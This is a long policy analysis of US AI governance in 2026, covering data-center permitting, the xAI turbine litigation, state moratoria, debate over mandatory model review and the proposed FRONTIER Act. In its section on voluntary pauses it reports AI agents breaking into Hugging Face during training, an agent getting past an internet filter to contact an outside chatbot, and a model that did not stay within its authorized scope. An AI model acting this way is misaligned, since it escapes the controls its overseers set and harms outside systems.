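Six months earlier, President Biden had tried to use federal land to influence what companies built and how they ran it. His Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each to lease for data centers able to train frontier models. Construction was to start by January 2026, with full operation by the end of 2027.

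Where the departments' legal powers allowed, a developer would have had to:

- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour
- pay the full cost of environmental reviews, transmission lines and eventual demolition, plus a market rent
- follow federal standards for protecting the site and its model weights
- let the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, help evaluate the models it trained or ran there
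- disclose its investors and keep out any that the government considered a security risk

Under the fourth condition, a developer that wanted to use federal land would have had to cooperate with the government's testing of its models, although Biden had no general power to make every developer do so. A company could have avoided this requirement by building on private land.

Trump revoked Biden's order when he signed his own, so those conditions no longer apply, but he kept the idea of offering federal land. In April 2025, the Energy Department had already asked the industry for input about building on its property, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025). That July, the department chose four sites to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

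The department's requests for proposals left developers to pay for construction and arrange their own grid connections. Trump's order requires neither clean power nor model testing. The department could still negotiate those terms in a lease, because its power over the land comes from statutes that the order didn't change.

### What xAI installed in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now SpaceXAI, shows what a company can do when it doesn't want to wait for the grid. At its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, it ran as many as 35 gas turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said had no permits. It applied for permits for 15 of them in January 2025, and the county health department approved those turbines, with about 247 megawatts of capacity, that July. The company removed the other 20, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's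 AI* recounts.

For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center across the state line.

| Date | What happened in Southaven |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and needed no air permit |
| August 1, 2025 | xAI began installing them |
| December 18, 2025 | It had at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts |
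| March 10, 2026 | The state issued an air permit for a separate, permanent plant with 41 turbines |
| April 14, 2026 | The NAACP sued over the temporary turbines |
| July 30, 2026 | The company announced an agreement with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 |
| October 30, 2026 | Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the suit |

The capacity and installation dates come from the NAACP's complaint, which The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) summarizes. In the complaint, the NAACP also estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the usual 250-ton permit threshold. The company says local air still meets federal standards. That may be true, but the plant could still have needed a permit, because the threshold depends on how much the plant could emit.

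The company's main defense was that its turbines were mobile. The NAACP replied that each weighed 200,000 pounds and was over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026). Brown agreed that the turbines didn't qualify for the exemption, since they were too large, didn't move under their own power, and weren't meant to move while operating.

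### The government takes xAI's side

In June the Justice Department asked Brown to let it join the case and end it. Its lawyers called the data center vital to national security and claimed that the federal government alone could stop a private suit under the Clean Air Act. The Pentagon's AI chief backed the request, and Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit Against Data* reports that he cited the military's use of Grok for intelligence and targeting.

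On October 19, Brown let the department join but rejected the rest. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that Congress wanted people to be able to sue even when federal and state officials "for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the law. Unless a higher court disagrees, a president who wants data centers built quickly can tell EPA not to enforce the law but can't stop neighbors from suing to enforce it.

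The neighbors' suit has been slow, though. The first turbines had been in place for 15 months when Brown ruled that they weren't mobile, and she had not yet ruled on the NAACP's May request to shut them down. Mississippi's regulator pointed out that it wasn't a party to the case and that her opinion didn't bind it. The regulator had recently let the company run some turbines for another five months because the permanent plant was late.

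Financial penalties may not deter a company of this size either. The maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act is about $124,000 a day per violation. If a court counted 15 months as one continuous violation, the company would owe at most $57 million, or less than 0.3 percent of its announced $20 billion investment in Southaven. Counting each turbine separately could bring the maximum above $1 billion, but courts often impose far less.

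The agreement with Mississippi probably won't slow the company much. It can replace the temporary turbines with the permanent plant, which will produce 1.2 gigawatts, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). The NAACP and its allies have also appealed that plant's permit. Winning that appeal could limit Colossus 2 more than removing turbines that the company already plans to replace.

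### EPA's new category for temporary turbines

EPA issued new emission standards for gas turbines on January 15, 2026, and both sides in the dispute can use parts of them. The law firm Clark Hill advises clients in *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) that the rule significantly reduces their permit obligations.

The rule created a category for small and medium temporary turbines. These can burn up to 850 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 85 megawatts at typical efficiency. A turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses its temporary status retroactively, and its owner can be liable for having followed the wrong standards from the start (EPA 2026). Counting from August 1, 2025, the 24 months would end just after xAI's July 2027 deadline for removing its turbines.

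EPA also considered treating portable turbines like mobile construction equipment, which would free them from the rules for stationary plants. But that exemption won't be available until the agency writes emission standards for portable turbines, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. The lack of an exemption was a problem for xAI's defense. A company that meets the emission limits for temporary turbines can also still be operating illegally, because a large plant needs a separate permit before construction.

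EPA also plans to propose a change to what counts as beginning construction, which could matter more. A company generally can't begin building a major source of pollution until it has its air permit. If EPA let companies build the parts that emit nothing before then, a developer could put up the server halls while it waited for permission to install turbines. The permit would then delay only the power plant. A state could also find it harder to refuse the permit after the developer had spent billions of dollars on the site.

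### How much water does a large site use?

Water use depends mainly on how the operator gets rid of heat. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If a site with 100 megawatts of computing used evaporation for all its cooling, it would need:

2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day ÷ 0.67 ≈ 3.6 million liters a day

That is about 950,000 gallons. The operator also has to drain some water as minerals build up, which might add a third and bring the total to about 1.25 million gallons, roughly what 4,200 American households use.

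| Cooling at a 100-megawatt site | Water use | Electricity for cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation all year | About 1.25 million gallons a day | Usually lowest |
| Evaporation on the 60 hottest days, outside air otherwise | The same on those days, but about 200,000 gallons a day over the year | In between |
| Sealed loop cooled by fans or chillers | Almost none after the first filling | Usually highest, especially in hot weather |

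Yearly averages can hide the main problem, which is that a site with evaporative cooling needs the most water during a heat wave, when the city's reservoirs may be low. Sealed loops avoid this but need more electricity, and some power plants also use a lot of water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, while generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion.

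No federal agency has a general power to approve or limit the water a data center withdraws. States decide who can take water from rivers and aquifers, and cities decide whether to supply a large customer. Federal water law mainly covers pollution. A data center that discharges cooling water into a river needs a Clean Water Act permit, usually from the state, but one that sends it to the city sewer follows local rules. Federal officials have more control when the water comes from a federal dam or reservoir.

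Builders also need a permit for the mud and chemicals that rain washes off a construction site. Mississippi says SpaceXAI started work on about 30 acres in Southaven without one. The regulator is seeking the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The company told investors that it might owe up to $6.1 million, equal to 244 days of maximum fines. A penalty that size would far exceed the $4,200 and $10,200 that Mississippi fined two smaller builders in earlier cases, but it would be about 0.03 percent of the planned investment.

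### States and cities that have stopped construction

New York became the first state to pause data center permits on July 14, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits for up to a year to data centers of 50 megawatts or more, unless it already considered the application complete. Officials will use the time to write common environmental standards, and the pause ends when those are ready, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

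New York's legislature had passed a broader bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on December 2 that the bill was on its way to Hochul. Maine's legislature also passed a freeze in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

Hochul's order shows that officials can use environmental permits to slow data center construction when they want to. The order probably has little effect on total US data center capacity. New York had only 205 megawatts of operating data centers in July, compared with 17,378 in Virginia and 7,036 in Texas, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview cited in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026). Companies had plans for another 9,797 megawatts in New York, but they can move many of those projects. The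 data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that the pause would push investment out of the state.

Texas is much harder to replace. Developers planned 98,633 megawatts there, about ten times as much as in New York, so the governor put far more potential construction at risk when he paused grid approvals in August 2026. Federal regulators have little power to pause approvals on the main Texas grid.

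Local governments have acted more often than states. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers. Some local governments lack the authority to impose a pause. *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (KBIA, 2026) reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected one after a state senator told them they couldn't impose it and threatened legal action. Developers have also gone to court, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced their bans.

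A national pause would prevent companies from moving to another state to build. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose one on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24. The bills would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). Developers could still move abroad, although the government could use chip export controls to make that harder.

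Both bills will lapse with this Congress. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next one, but Trump could veto a moratorium, and many governors of both parties want the investment.

### Could a future president use these laws as a brake?

Without a new statute, a president could slow some projects, mostly those with their own gas plants. EPA could write stricter standards for turbines, drop the category for temporary turbines and sue companies that build without permits. It can also block a state permit that doesn't follow the Clean Air Act. In *Alaska v. EPA* (2004), the Supreme Court upheld EPA's orders stopping construction of a new generator at a zinc mine because the state had unreasonably accepted weaker pollution controls. A data center with its own power plant would be in much the same position.

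The Clean Air Act also limits delay by requiring officials to grant or deny a major construction permit within a year of receiving a complete application. If a developer installs good pollution controls and meets the other requirements, officials can't deny it a permit because they think its next model is dangerous.

An order to stop all federal permits for data centers would be vulnerable in court. Trump issued a similar order for wind farms on his first day back in office. In December 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts threw out the resulting freeze because the agencies had not given adequate reasons for it. A president who halted data center permits over AI safety would have to explain how that concern relates to clean air or wetlands.

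The federal government can attach more conditions to data centers on federal land. A new administration could bring back Biden's terms for future leases, including model evaluations, and require full environmental reviews where Trump's agencies had relied on exclusions. But a developer that found the terms too strict could build on private land in a willing state and draw its power from the grid. Federal officials would then have little ability to slow the project through environmental law.

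## How far should the government reach into a company's decision to release a model?

Almost everyone in the debate accepts some government testing of the most capable models. They disagree about whether testing should be mandatory and whether officials should be able to block a release. Congress could probably give the executive branch both powers, within constitutional limits, but it had not done so by December 2026.

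### Who wants what

The White House considers oversight of all new models overreach and prefers voluntary testing. It has also opposed state efforts to require more. In February 2026 it told the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the senate. The administration seems to object to permanent requirements more than to intervention, since it took two of Anthropic's models offline four months after stating its opposition to the bill.

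The Cato Institute's analyst accepts voluntary review but fears that officials will use it against companies they dislike. That fear is plausible, because a federal judge has since found that the administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

OpenAI wants mandatory testing, and on June 3 its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, as the blogger TheZvi notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, and independent assessors would check the developers. But CAISI could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In a later statement, OpenAI also asked governments to agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop.

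Eight days after OpenAI's June paper, Anthropic went further and proposed a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked for outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

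In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies that spend very large amounts on AI research, instead of regulating individual models. A regulator could then look at a developer's security and internal use of its models, and wouldn't need a new threshold whenever training methods changed.

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely more on lawsuits. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it was careful. He would also let courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a disaster too large for it to cover.

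Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, wants to combine mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

### What companies have held back on their own

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, to selected organizations, though no law required it to. Two months later it put Fable 5, which had heavier safeguards, on general sale. Anthropic therefore delayed public access and restricted what ordinary customers could do, but it still sold the product.

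OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 20 an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

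These pauses were voluntary, but OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment and knew that the government had recently shut down a competitor's models. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of self-restraint. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Outsiders probably wouldn't have known about the problem if OpenAI had released the model anyway. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, though, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its main source of income.

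OpenAI's competitors went ahead with their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, initially with restricted access. Neither had promised to stop when OpenAI did, and neither is known to have had the same problem. Still, a company deciding whether to delay its next model can expect its competitors to keep selling theirs.

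Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $2 billion in sales if its main competitor also waits, and $5 billion if the competitor releases a model and takes some of its customers. The developer expects an early release to cost it $3 billion in lawsuits and lost trust. It would wait in the first case but not in the second, even though the model is equally dangerous in both.

In February, Anthropic revised its safety policy so that it would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor. Voluntary restraint seems most reliable when the delay is short, the company is ahead, or it has another good product to sell.

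Amodei's proposal to coordinate on pace is meant to solve this, but competitors that agree to release products more slowly may violate antitrust law. The government could help through section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsored and approved for national defense. That section is permanent, unlike the act's powers over contracts and surveys. Officials would still have to show that slowing AI development serves national defense.

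### Testing the main arguments

The best argument for mandatory rules is that other people bear much of the risk. A hospital that loses its computers in a cyberattack had no say in when the developer released the model. Suppose an extra month of testing costs the developer $500 million and removes a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected benefit is $1 billion, twice the cost. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected benefit is just $100 million, so it will release early.

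Liability could correct this if victims could prove which model caused the harm and the developer could afford to pay, but neither is certain after a very large cyberattack. But a delay also keeps the model from defenders such as the hospital, and that is a reason to give them early access rather than make everyone wait.

Opponents of mandatory review say officials know too little about the technology. That objection is fair today, because CAISI has a budget of $10 million and has struggled to keep a director. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized ten times as much, $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The government also knows things that developers don't, such as which weaknesses foreign spies are trying to exploit.

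An expert agency can still depend too much on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that borrowed most of its testers and computing power from developers could have the same problem.

Mandatory rules may also help large companies by burdening smaller competitors more heavily. A $10 million audit would be 0.1 percent of a $10 billion development budget but 10 percent of a $100 million one. The usual remedy is to exempt companies that spend less. Rep. Obernolte's office makes this argument for his bill, which applies its main duties only to firms with very large AI budgets. An exemption works well for audits, but an exempt company could still build a dangerous model if training became much cheaper.

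Supporters of light regulation, such as Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, fear that regulation will make the United States fall behind China. How much a rule would set developers back depends on what it delays. If a developer can keep training its next model while officials test the current one, a 30-day review delays each release by a month, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next. The developer still loses a month of sales and of learning from customers. An order to stop training would set it back much more.

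Some lawmakers also want to reduce the competitive pressure directly. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would let American laboratories work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests.

The most serious objection to a license is that officials could misuse it for political ends. An agency that dislikes a company can keep asking questions about its application while competitors sell their models. If the agency never rejects the application, it never has to give a reason that a judge could examine. Public criteria, a firm deadline and an outside appeal would make this harder. A duty to publish safety plans is less open to abuse because the company can release its model while the agency asks questions.

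### What the Constitution allows

A law requiring permission to release a model could conflict with the First Amendment. The closest case began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license, and he sued.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel in California ruled for Bernstein 2–1. The judges reasoned that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They treated the license requirement as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official approval before speaking, which courts allow only in narrow circumstances. The regulations gave officials broad discretion, no firm deadline and little supervision by judges. But the full court decided to rehear the case and withdrew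 the opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected.

A developer could use these cases most easily to defend publishing an open-weight model. The comparison is inexact because a model's weights, unlike source code, are billions of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Selling access to a closed model is even further from what Bernstein did.

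The government would argue that it was regulating what a model does, not the ideas in it. That argument worked in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where an appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs. The argument would be more convincing if the government were testing a model's hacking ability than if it were reviewing the model's political answers.

If courts treated a license as a restraint on speech, Congress would need to include the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time and then either allow the film or go to court to justify banning it. A law that required licenses for models but set no deadline for the government's decision would fail that test.

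Disclosure rules raise a smaller problem, which is that they force a company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A developer would have a weaker objection to reporting the theft of its weights, which is a plain fact about a security breach.

Due process generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let federal inspectors close dangerous mines immediately because the owners could get a prompt hearing. A power to stop a dangerous model could work the same way, but officials would need evidence of an emergency.

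A president who tried to license models without a new law would also face the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The government would struggle to find such authorization in a law about exports or wartime production. Congress can grant the power explicitly, but its law would still have to respect free speech and due process.

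### Four questions for any review

Any review system needs a trigger, a time limit, a rule for what happens when the time runs out, and someone to hear appeals. The table compares five systems. The FRONTIER Act is the part of the Great American AI Act that deals with the most capable models.

| System | What triggers it | How long it lasts | When time runs out | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
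| Voluntary review under the June 2026 order | A classified hacking threshold, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The developer can legally go ahead | Nobody |
| Export letter, as in June 2026 | The Commerce Department's judgment | No limit | The restriction stays until the department lifts it | No formal appeal; only limited court review |
| License, on the model of drug approval | The company's wish to sell | Usually 10 to 12 months for a new drug | The product stays off the market | The agency, then a federal appeals court |
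| Audits under the FRONTIER Act | Training compute, revenue and AI spending | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | Nothing, since the release doesn't have to wait | A court, if the government seeks a penalty |
| Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | The order lapses unless the department issues a further one | The Commerce Department, then a federal court in Washington |

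The third question, what happens if officials don't respond, matters most to a company in a dispute. If the company can then release its model, officials have to finish their work or find a specific reason to intervene. If it must wait for approval, it has to persuade them, and a short-staffed agency can block a product just by being slow. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would make review mandatory but allow release if officials don't respond, which puts it between a voluntary review and a drug-style license.

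### One model under three systems

Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1 and could release it on April 1. Expert testers need 42 days to discover that users can get around its safeguards and use it to attack hospital software, so they find the weakness on April 12. The developer then needs two weeks to fix it.

**Voluntary review.** The government gets the model on March 1 and finds nothing in its 30 days. Trusted partners get the model on April 1, and the developer plans a public release for April 15. On April 12 the testers report the weakness. The developer can wait for the fix or release on schedule. If it releases on schedule, the public has the flawed version for 11 days.

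Under a licensing rule, the developer has to wait for approval. It fixes the weakness by April 26, and the agency takes another two weeks to check the repair. The public gets a safer model on May 10, but hospitals that could have used it to find other flaws have to wait until then.

Under a **report-and-audit** approach, the developer publishes a safety report and releases the model on April 1. Its outside auditor finds the weakness on April 12. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model on April 15.

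| System | Public release | Days the public has the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review, developer doesn't wait | April 15 | 11 |
| Voluntary review, developer waits for the fix | April 26 | 0 |
| License | May 10 | 0 |
| Report and audit, no emergency order | April 1 | 25 |
| Report and audit, with an order on April 15 | April 1 | 14 |

The license does best in this example because the testers find a real weakness and the agency works quickly. If the model had no serious flaw, the license would only have delayed its release. The example also assumes that nothing goes wrong before release. In the summer's incidents, the agents broke into outside systems while developers were still testing them, so a license that covered only sales would have come too late.

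### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 269-page draft covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. These requirements, and a freeze on some state laws, would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

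The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills so that different House committees could consider them. Over the summer, the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. The main safety provisions became the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan and four other members.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duties grow with the size of the company.

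| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan, and have a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also let a licensed verifier assess its safety continuously |

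A company has to meet both tests to reach a higher level, so a startup that spent $3 billion on a powerful model but had no customers would not need a safety plan or an audit. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't extend the law to smaller models if better training methods made them dangerous.

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own plan. The licensed verifier has the harder job of deciding whether the plan and the company's other precautions are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to compare, for example, faster medical research with a small chance of a deadly attack, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

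Fathom, a group that supports the bill, favors competing verifiers because they can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. The government could revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. The main danger is that companies will choose the most lenient verifier. The department would write rules against conflicts of interest, but the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a disaster. Losing the license would therefore be their main penalty for poor work.

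### How the emergency orders would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm has to involve certain causes, such as a weapon or a model escaping control. An order would work as follows:

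1. The secretary issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The department must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and it has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. By then, the secretary must have issued a final order with written reasons or let the model go.
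4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding on current facts.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could mean up to 10 years in prison.

The bill would give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June, including a hearing and written reasons for a final order. But a court couldn't review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. Anthropic's shutdown lasted 18 days, so the same suspension under this bill would probably have ended before a judge could examine the evidence.

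The definition of an emergency is also loose. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", which could cover a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself isn't close. A secretary could argue that any model with strong hacking skills qualifies. The secretary would also appoint the official who runs the program and could issue an order without that official's agreement, so one political appointee would control both the program and the orders.

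The bill would bar the government from using other laws to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not stop another export letter. Lutnick's stated concern in June was that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and a future secretary could cite the same concern to avoid the bill's limits.

### Where the bill stood in December

Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Neither is known to have happened. In September, Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats had unsuccessfully asked the speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

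Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico, as summarized by Lau and colleagues, she would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The current bill lapses with this Congress, so she will have to introduce a new one.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House on their own but will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for safety rules but calls the timing uncertain.

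*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on December 1, neither a Republican state lawmaker nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive law within a year, and an industry representative doubted that Congress would pass anything broad.

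### Should a federal law override the states?

The hardest part of the negotiations is preemption, when federal law displaces state law. A president can't preempt state laws by executive order alone. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the administration has since tried to discourage those laws through lawsuits and funding conditions. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center objects that the FTC has no power to override state AI laws.

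Pressure can change a law even without a final court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending.

Technology companies want one set of rules. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, a figure that depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The estimate is therefore weak evidence, but a company that has to file three different reports on the same incident has a reasonable complaint.

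State lawmakers answer that Congress has been too slow. In June, 203 of them from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Unions and consumer groups also objected to the draft, and the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected it as a basis for discussion.

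The FRONTIER Act covers less than the draft did, but its preemption clause has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue if it relies on general law, but the main duties in the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, would be at risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 as a target, along with laws in New York and Illinois. Because the clause says "new", a state might argue that it doesn't cover obligations under a law already in force.

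In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would leave stricter state laws in place. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, while one state allowed 15 days and another only three. Under the July bill, the seven-day deadline would apply in every state. Under a federal minimum, it would replace the 15-day deadline, but a company operating nationwide would still have to meet the three-day one.

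Many rules are harder to compare than deadlines. One state might require a yearly audit and publish all of it, while federal law required two audits a year but let companies remove sensitive details. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it wasn't clear whether a federal agency, the states or the courts would decide which protects the public better.
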